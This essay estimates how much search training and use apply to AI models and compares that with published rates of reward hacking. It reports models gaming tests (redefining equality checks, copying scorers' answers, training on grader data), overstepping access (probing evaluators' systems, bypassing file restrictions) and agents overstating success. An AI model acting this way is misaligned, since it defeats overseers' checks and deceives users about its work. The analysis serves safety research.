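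Another experiment tested for misaligned actions when nobody was trying to misuse the model. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that turned a model into an assistant for some business or profession, then gave it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude overall, and 0.19 on the questions where no instructions in the small test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not. They caution that a model's choices on such questions may not reflect its behaviour elsewhere.

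They tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 queries to one day of ChatGPT traffic would take about six and a half. They expect the same line to extend that far, but its slope is fitted to ten points, and a small error in the slope causes a larger error in the forecast the further the line is extended. In the example above, −ln *Q* falls to 75% of its value with each tenfold increase in queries, and the worst of 3 billion queries would have an elicitation probability of about 10%. If −ln *Q* actually fell to 90% of its value each time, that probability would be about one in 2,000.

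Extending the line would not solve the problem of changing queries, because all the forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two distributions differ, but they note that attackers adapt to a model and users find new purposes for it. They suggest building test sets from past use, which helps with ordinary queries but not with attacks that nobody has invented yet.

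### Making rare outputs easier to measure

Angell and colleagues focus on the resources needed to measure elicitation probabilities. They gave five small safety-trained models 313 openly harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 samples, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

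Their method, *importance sampling*, avoids most of this sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration:

estimated probability = average of [*h* × P(answer | original model) ÷ P(answer | altered model)]

where *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth. The correction works well only if the two models remain fairly similar. They therefore tune the strength of the alteration, and may switch back to the original model after the first few tokens.

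The importance sampling estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. A 20-fold gain would cut the 3 billion cases needed to rule out a one-in-a-billion behaviour to 150 million, which is still more than most developers could afford. Some of the estimates were below one in a billion, but the plain samples used for comparison contained only 10,000 answers per request, too few to confirm probabilities that small.

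Small changes in a request's wording greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective, which produced 7,725 queries. The model Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when the question was reworded in one of these ways. A test that includes only one version of each request can therefore miss most of the danger.

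They then used 30% of the 7,725 queries to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. This is much easier than Jones and colleagues' task, because the second set was only a little more than twice as large as the first. The split was also random, so almost every query in the second set reworded a request that also appeared in the first. The result shows that measured query risks can replace the fixed-sentence shortcut, but it doesn't show that a forecast would hold for new kinds of request.

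The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that do not reason at length. Agents that work for hours have many more opportunities to make harmful mistakes, and estimating their risk with this method would require a model of how users reply.

### When use becomes search

A user who regenerates an answer three times and keeps the best of the four has run a best-of-4 search, using their own satisfaction as the proxy score. This search is worth up to 2 bits. If a billion users do the same, they run a billion separate searches, each worth up to 2 bits.

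Retrying until something works can make a user much more likely to accept a cheat. Suppose a coding agent has a 1% chance per attempt of solving a difficult task honestly and a 0.1% chance of passing the tests by cheating. A user who runs it once has a one-in-1,000 chance of receiving a cheat. If the user reruns it until the tests pass, about one accepted solution in 11 will be a cheat, because 1.1% of attempts pass and 0.1% pass by cheating. Harder tasks make this worse, since honest passes become rarer while cheating may stay just as easy.

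Selection can accumulate when people copy one another's prompts and agent set-ups (the instructions, tools and permissions an agent runs with). If a thousand developers each try a variation and then all adopt the one that finishes the most tasks, their next thousand variations build on that better version. Two such rounds could in principle match the best of a million independent variations. The winning set-up might finish more tasks partly because it lets the agent act without asking permission, and that feature would spread with it.

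OpenAI has made such copying easier. 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's September conference, reports that OpenAI released the code of the framework behind its agents, redesigned how users find plug-ins, and introduced agents that a business can configure once for a whole role, such as accounting. These changes don't show how strongly people select among set-ups, because a set-up may spread on a well-known developer's recommendation, whether or not it scores better than the alternatives.

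The largest potential effect comes from training on use. Chatterji and colleagues excluded anyone who had opted out of sharing messages for model training, which implies that OpenAI may train on other users' conversations. They also measured answer quality through direct user feedback and an automatic classifier that estimates user satisfaction. They used these measures to describe how people use ChatGPT, but a developer who trained a model to raise either one would turn ordinary conversations into candidates.

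The raw count could grow very quickly. If users rated one answer in a thousand, 2.6 billion messages a day would give 2.6 million rated answers, and two days of them would roughly equal the 5.3 million rollouts in R1-Zero's entire training. A classifier could score every message. But each rating would carry less information than a score in GRPO, because the model usually writes only one answer to each message. Without other answers to the same question, it is hard to tell whether a low rating reflects a bad answer, a hard question or an irritable user.

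Adding all use to the search would still be wrong, because most use is exposure, without a shared score or selection that builds up over time. Nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations are about practical guidance, finding information or writing, according to Chatterji and colleagues, and one person's training plan doesn't compete with another person's email. The model also stays the same from one message to the next unless its developer updates it. Counting a year of messages as candidates, at 3 billion a day, would give about 1.1 trillion candidates, or 40 bits of selection, even though almost none of those messages took part in any selection.

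This objection is right about effective n, but the number of accidents stays the same. A harmful behaviour with a probability of one in a billion still occurs three times a day, whether or not anything selects for it.

Rarity also limits what user feedback can reinforce. If users rate one answer in a thousand, a one-in-a-billion behaviour is rated about once in 11 months, too rarely for training to strengthen it directly. A one-in-a-million behaviour occurs 3,000 times a day, and users rate three of those. If users like it and each update of the model doubles its odds, after ten updates it would be a one-in-a-thousand behaviour and occur 3 million times a day. User feedback is therefore more likely to reinforce a habit that is already fairly common, such as flattery, than a very rare exploit. A classifier that scored every message would weaken this limit, because it would score a one-in-a-billion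 behaviour all three times it occurs each day.

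## Adding up the estimate and checking it against observed failures

This estimate is for a hypothetical frontier model of late 2026 with about 100 billion active parameters. Its developer trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and long agent tasks, and about a billion people use it. The table gives a low, middle and high value for each quantity.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
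|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per task | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| Rollouts per run | 5 million | 50 million | 1.7 billion |
| Share of rollouts left after the correlation discount | 10% | 25% | 100% |
| Optimizer conversion, in base-policy draws per trained answer | 10 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Runs the developer chooses among | 1 | 10 | 122 |
| Search per query, as an effective n | 1 | 16 | 1,000 |
| Exposures per year | 1 billion | 1.6 trillion | 8.4 trillion |

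Amazon used groups of 8, DeepSeek used groups of 16, and *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used groups of up to 64 in its training runs. The values for rollouts per run are roughly R1-Zero's count, the most that Kimi K3's sandboxes allow, and the compute ceiling for a model of this size. The discount is partly a guess. Its middle value comes from the earlier example in which 160 cheats fell into only 40 groups.

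The optimizer conversion is the least certain input. Bhatnagar measured about eight draws for an image generator, and hundreds or more for some prompts. For an agent that must get many steps right, the figure could be thousands or millions, but no laboratory has published a measurement for a frontier model.

The low value for exposures is the estimated 2.9 million long agent tasks a day on Google's models. The middle value is 4.4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, and the high value is 23 billion short questions a day. Which value to use depends on whether the behaviour requires an agent, such as deleting someone's files, or is possible for any chatbot, such as inventing a quotation.

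### Selection and exposure totals

The effective n behind one answer a user receives is the product of the optimizer conversion, the number of runs and the search per query. The number of rollouts is not a separate factor because the optimizer conversion already measures what the rollouts achieved.

The number of rollouts instead affects whether training ever comes across a rare cheat. Multiplying the rollouts per run by the correlation discount gives the number of independent chances to find one. These rollouts don't all compete in one large contest, so they have no tail reach of their own.

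| Total | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective n behind one returned answer | 10 | 160,000 | 120 billion |
| The same in bits of selection | 3.3 | 17.3 | 36.8 |
| Tail reach, normal scores, in standard deviations | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Tail reach, power law with exponent 3 | 2.2 | 54 | 5,000 |
| Independent chances to find a rare cheat in one run | 500,000 | 12.5 million | 1.7 billion |
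| Exposures per year | 1 billion | 1.6 trillion | 8.4 trillion |

Suppose the base policy produces a certain cheat once in a billion attempts. The chance that one training run includes it is about 0.05% in the low column, 1.2% in the middle and 82% in the high column. If training leaves the cheat's probability unchanged, users encounter it about once a year in the low column, 1,600 times a year in the middle and 8,400 times a year in the high column. In the middle column, users would encounter the cheat several times a day even though it would probably not appear in a training run.

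A trick that works on just one task competes only within that task's group of 8 to 64 rollouts, which counts for 3 to 6 bits each time the task comes up.

### Choosing among runs

Developers usually train more than one version of a model. Amazon's service hosted 122 training runs in two weeks, and keeping the best of 122 runs adds at most log₂ 122, or 6.9 bits. Yan and colleagues divide the runs into four campaigns and do not describe choosing a single best run from all 122, so selection at Amazon probably added fewer bits.

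Such a choice improves ordinary performance only modestly. Yan and colleagues compared two ways of grading in six pairs of runs. The pass rate on held-out tasks differed by an average of 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 4.2. The width of that interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 points in the pass rate of a single run. The best of 122 similar runs would then score, on average, only about 3.3 points above the mean.

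All 7 bits could still go toward selecting a cheat. Suppose one of 122 runs learns to fool its tests and scores well above the others. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring run will always pick that one, compared with once in 122 times if they picked at random.

Developers can also select against cheating. Deng and colleagues built a simulator of how reward hacking spreads during training and used it to compare orders of training tasks. They then ran real training with four orders that looked promising. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6% later than it did with four standard orders. One of the standard orders, which started with easy tasks, let hacking become dominant earlier than many of the other orders did. This may be because the hard tasks came late and all together, when honest solutions were too rare to compete with a cheat.

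### Which assumption moves the answer most

Each row below changes one input from its lowest to its highest value and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input | Effective n at its low value | Effective n at its high value | Difference in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer conversion | 1,600 | 160 million | 16.6 |
| Search per query | 10,000 | 10 million | 10.0 |
| Runs to choose among | 16,000 | 2 million | 6.9 |

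Of the inputs, the optimizer conversion matters most, but the shape of the tail matters even more. If scores are normally distributed, moving the conversion across its whole range raises the expected best score from 3.4 to 5.8 standard deviations. If they follow a power law with exponent 3, the same change raises the tail reach from 12 to about 540.

For pass/fail scores, the number of rollouts becomes the main uncertainty, varying by a factor of 340 between the low and high columns, compared with a factor of 10 for the correlation discount.

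### Common errors

Double counting is the easiest mistake to make. Someone might multiply the 50 million rollouts by the optimizer conversion of 1,000 because both are part of training. That would add 25.6 bits to the middle column and raise it to about 43. Counting sandboxes as rollouts is a smaller version of the same error, and would have doubled the count in Amazon's 20-step test run.

Another error is to pool separate contests. The middle column implies about 26 trillion drafts a year. Choosing one draft from all of them would give 44.5 bits of selection, but each returned answer is chosen from only 16 drafts, which gives 4 bits.

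Treating all KL divergence as selection causes the largest errors. A drift of 20 nats would then put 1.3 billion draws in the middle column instead of 1,000, although 1.3 billion is only an upper bound.

Mixing two baselines also counts training twice. Suppose a cheat appears in 1% of the trained model's answers. That rate already includes the effect of training and of the choice among runs, so only the search per query remains to be added. If the scorer prefers the cheat, best-of-16 returns it about 15% of the time. Combining the 1% with the full effective n of 160,000 would wrongly make the cheat look inevitable in every answer.

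### Rates of reward hacking in published tests

If training searches widely enough to find and reinforce cheats, finished models should sometimes cheat. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) examines OpenAI's o3 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and HCAST, a larger set of mostly software tasks. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* repeats one of the research tasks on a small scale. *BenchShield* (2026) looks for exploits in recorded runs of AI agents.

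| Test | Runs with reward hacking | Share |
|---|---|---|
| METR, o3 on HCAST | 8 of 1,087 | 0.7% |
| METR, o3 on RE-Bench | 39 of 128 | 30% |
| METR, o3 on the RE-Bench task "Optimize LLM Foundry" | 21 of 21 | 100% |
| *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, o3 on one task | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| *BenchShield*, agents | 314 of 456 | 69% |

o3's cheating was concentrated in a few tasks, which the averages don't show. All 39 cases on RE-Bench came from three tasks with a total of 73 runs, and o3 did not cheat in any of the other 55 runs. All eight cases on HCAST came from two kinds of task with a total of 24 runs. METR found no cheating in the other 1,063 HCAST runs, so by the rule of three the rate there is probably below 0.3%. An estimate that uses a single *p* for the model will therefore be far too high for most tasks and far too low for a few.

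METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function there. The tasks may also have been harder. Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation, at least for the worst task. METR added different instructions to that task's prompt and ran each version 20 times. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods that the designer probably intended. In the replication, a more specific instruction about the situation reduced cheating from ten runs in ten to three in ten.

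The 69% in *BenchShield* may not be typical of agents' work in general, but the timing of the exploits is useful for counting. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, so stopping every run halfway would have prevented more than half of the first attempts. The median first success came 76% of the way through. A thousand short rollouts therefore give an agent fewer chances to cheat than a thousand long ones. The count also depends on whether it covers runs or exploits, because the 314 runs contained 419 separate exploits, a third more.

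Newer models still cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which models had to break into simulated computer systems within set rules. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In one test, a configuration error had made the task impossible to solve honestly, so only cheats could score. The model then ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems.

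*Reward Hacking*, a summary of tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes two tricks that no earlier model had shown. In one, the model had to speed up a training program, and it moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part. In the other, it had to forecast a series of numbers, and it found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting program on that data.

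*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects further rates. The software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at coding problems, and the reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The research organisation Transluce found severe cases of agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work in nearly 2% of the real coding sessions it examined. If that rate applied to a billion agent tasks a year, there would be about 20 million severe cases, and none would need a wide search at the time of use.

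If the amount of search alone determined the rate of cheating, more heavily trained models would cheat more. Capability is a rough stand-in for the amount of training, and the evidence on it is mixed. AISI found no clear trend across its models. Rogero cites two comparisons in which more capable models generally cheated more, though one company's models were an exception in each, and a third in which more capable models cheated less. Developers also train against cheating, so a finished model's cheating rate reflects both what the search found and what later training removed.

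### Cases that the tests miss

Detection is imperfect, so most of these rates are minimums. For runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, METR had people inspect unusually high scores and a second model read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two cases, transcript reading alone found another two, and score inspection alone found one more.

Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap. If the two methods work independently, the estimated total is the number found by one, times the number found by the other, divided by the number found by both. Here that is 3 × 4 / 2, or 6, so both methods probably missed about one case. The transcript reader found four of the estimated six. METR relied on it for HCAST, and if it missed a similar share there, the eight cases found would imply a total of 12. These counts are very small, but a correction of this size would hardly affect an estimate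 that is uncertain by factors of thousands.

Undetected cheating distorts the optimizer conversion much more. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither number reliable. An analyst who matched a trained model's raw scores to those of its base policy would attribute all the gains from cheating to the search. That is correct for measuring selection on the proxy score, but it overstates how much better the model has become at the work.

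### Working back to a starting probability

A training log can show how rare an exploit was at the start. If the exploit first appears in the *N*th independent rollout, the best single guess for its starting probability is 1/*N*, with a 95% interval from about 1/(40*N*) to 3.7/*N*. For an exploit that first appears in the millionth rollout, the interval runs from about one in 40 million to one in 270,000.

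Published accounts rarely record this moment. Huang and colleagues describe many exploits on DeepSeek's sandbox platform but don't say how often or when they occurred. Agents forged requests from users, searched log files for leaked answers, and tried to overwrite the program that runs their commands. After DeepSeek restricted access to certain files, one agent tried to reach them through an obscure operation that swaps the contents of two files. The attempt damaged the file system and shut it down. If the trick appeared only once on one unit of the platform, its probability per sandbox could be around one in 3 million if that unit had been in use for a day, or one in a billion if it had been in use for a year.

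Even a date would not be enough, because the agent found this operation in response to a new restriction. Rogero describes a similar sequence at OpenAI, where models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months. OpenAI patched the weaknesses and continued training, and within days the models had found another way to use the same system to communicate. Because the patch changed which actions the models tried next, the rollouts from before it are a poor guide to the probability of the new exploit.

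Accounts of training more often record when an exploit took over than when it first appeared, which is long before. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give the best data for relating the two times. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, using other models to judge its answers. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, like a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". One judge accepted each of these on more than 60% of problems.

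The base policy almost never wrote such answers. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses matched any of 14 known patterns, or about one in 9,200. Lyu and colleagues therefore made the patterns more common by adding them to the examples used in an earlier stage of training, at rates between 0.3% and 4% each. Before the reinforcement learning began, they multiplied how often the model wrote each pattern by how often the judge accepted it. The product gives the expected number of rewarded samples per step. (They call it the pattern's exposure, a different use of the word from the one in the tables above.)

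In 12 of the main runs, at least one pattern took over, meaning that its share of successful false answers on test problems rose by at least five percentage points. The first to do so was always the one with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone picked out the right pattern in only six of the 12 runs. Before its takeover, each pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded samples. This gives a way to work backwards:

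starting probability ≈ rewarded samples before takeover ÷ (rollouts before takeover × share the judge accepts × growth factor)

The growth factor is needed because a pattern becomes more common as training reinforces it. In these experiments, the winning patterns were rewarded at 1.2 to 3.4 times their starting rate.

For one check, the team built a judge that accepted every answer that lacked the box meant to mark the final result. The exploit took over at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 samples that used it. At 256 rollouts per step, that was 38,400 rollouts, so one in 128 had used the exploit on average. Dividing this rate by the growth factor gives a starting probability between one in 150 and one in 440. Someone who mistook the takeover for the exploit's first appearance would have estimated one in 38,400, roughly 90 to 250 times too low.

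### Would a larger run have found the rare patterns?

Lyu and colleagues also trained the model without adding the patterns. In one such run, only 5 of 76,800 samples matched any pattern, and none of the patterns became dominant. This slightly supports the bounded-search objection, because the judge had real loopholes and the model occasionally hit them by chance, but it did not learn to exploit them in training.

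At the same rate, a run of 50 million rollouts would contain about 3,300 such samples. That is well above the 234 to 804 that preceded a takeover, although the 3,300 covers all 14 patterns and includes samples the judge would reject. If takeover depends on the total number of rewarded samples, loopholes that were safe in the small run might not be safe in a large one. A pattern that starts in one in 100,000 rollouts and is always accepted by the judge would collect 500 rewards over 50 million rollouts, even if it never became more common.

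But the number of rewards per step may matter instead of the total. In the main runs, no pattern took over if it started with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step, or 0.75% of the rollouts. In the run without added patterns, a matching sample appeared only about once in 60 steps, and later updates may erase the effect of one reward before the next arrives. The experiments cannot separate the two explanations because they lasted 300 steps, and 1.92 rewards per step over 300 steps is 576, which is inside the range for the total. For patterns that did take over, the time needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the starting rate. That fits a fixed total, but nobody has tested it at rates as low as one in 100,000.

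Task difficulty also matters. All the takeovers happened on hard problems, and on easy ones even patterns with up to 9.4 expected rewards per step stayed rare. GRPO compares answers within a group, so a single accepted answer among eight gets seven times the reinforcement that each accepted answer gets when seven of the eight are accepted. On an easy problem, a cheat competes with honest answers that earn the same reward. The count of chances in training should therefore give most weight to rollouts on tasks the model usually fails.

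Deng and colleagues found less regularity when they compared different training recipes. They studied 325 runs on programming problems, averaging about 59,000 rollouts each, and defined takeover as the step at which half of the rollouts cheated. A higher initial rate of hacking did not always lead to an earlier takeover. The learning rate, the order of tasks and the number of rollouts per task all changed the timing. The timing also varied so much between repeated runs of one recipe that the median of five runs differed from the median of five others by 24% on average.

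The two results are compatible because Lyu and colleagues used one recipe and compared patterns within a run, while Deng and colleagues compared starting models and recipes. Cheats also differ in how well they spread to other tasks. In one of Deng and colleagues' environments, wrong programs that happened to pass the visible tests were fairly common at first, but programs with the expected outputs written directly into the code eventually dominated, despite starting out much rarer. A starting probability inferred from when a cheat took over is therefore trustworthy only if the growth factor comes from a similar recipe and a similar kind of cheat.

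### Common exploits and the size of n

We can compare the observed rates with the optimizer conversion in the hypothetical model. If the base policy cheats with probability *p* and the trained model with probability *q*, the pass-rate formula gives *n*, the number of equivalent draws for that behaviour. This number depends almost entirely on *p*, which METR did not measure.

| Assumed base-policy rate | Equivalent draws if the trained model cheats in 0.7% of runs | Equivalent draws if it cheats in 30% of runs |
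|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | Less than 1 | 36 |
| One in 10,000 | 74 | 3,600 |
| One in a million | 7,400 | 360,000 |
| One in a billion | 7.4 million | 360 million |

All three columns of the estimate can therefore fit o3's rate on RE-Bench. The low conversion of 10 fits if the base policy already cheated about once in 28 attempts, the middle value of 1,000 if it cheated once in 2,750, and the high value of a million if it cheated once in 2.75 million.

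A high starting rate is quite plausible for many of the observed exploits. In one of METR's examples, o3 had to write a fast program whose output a scorer would compare with the correct answer. It searched the running program for the answer the scorer had already calculated, then returned that answer. In another, it redefined the equality test so that every comparison came out true. A random program would hardly ever do either, but a model that knows the programming language and can read the scorer may need only a few lines of reasoning to think of either exploit. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan in the first example followed the user's intention, it answered no every time.

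The test's main limit is that exploits common under the base policy need little search. Their appearance in finished models shows that a small *n* can be enough for reward hacking, but it does not show that *n* is large, and it gives little information about exploits that start at a probability of one in a billion.

To get evidence for a large *n*, a developer would have to measure how often the same exploit appears before and after training. Suppose the developer drew 174,760 samples from a base policy, as many as Lyu and colleagues did, and never saw a particular exploit. The rule of three would put its rate below about one in 58,000. If the trained model then used the exploit in 30% of attempts, training would have been equivalent, for that behaviour, to selecting from at least 21,000 draws. Raising that minimum to about 120 million would take a billion samples without the exploit.
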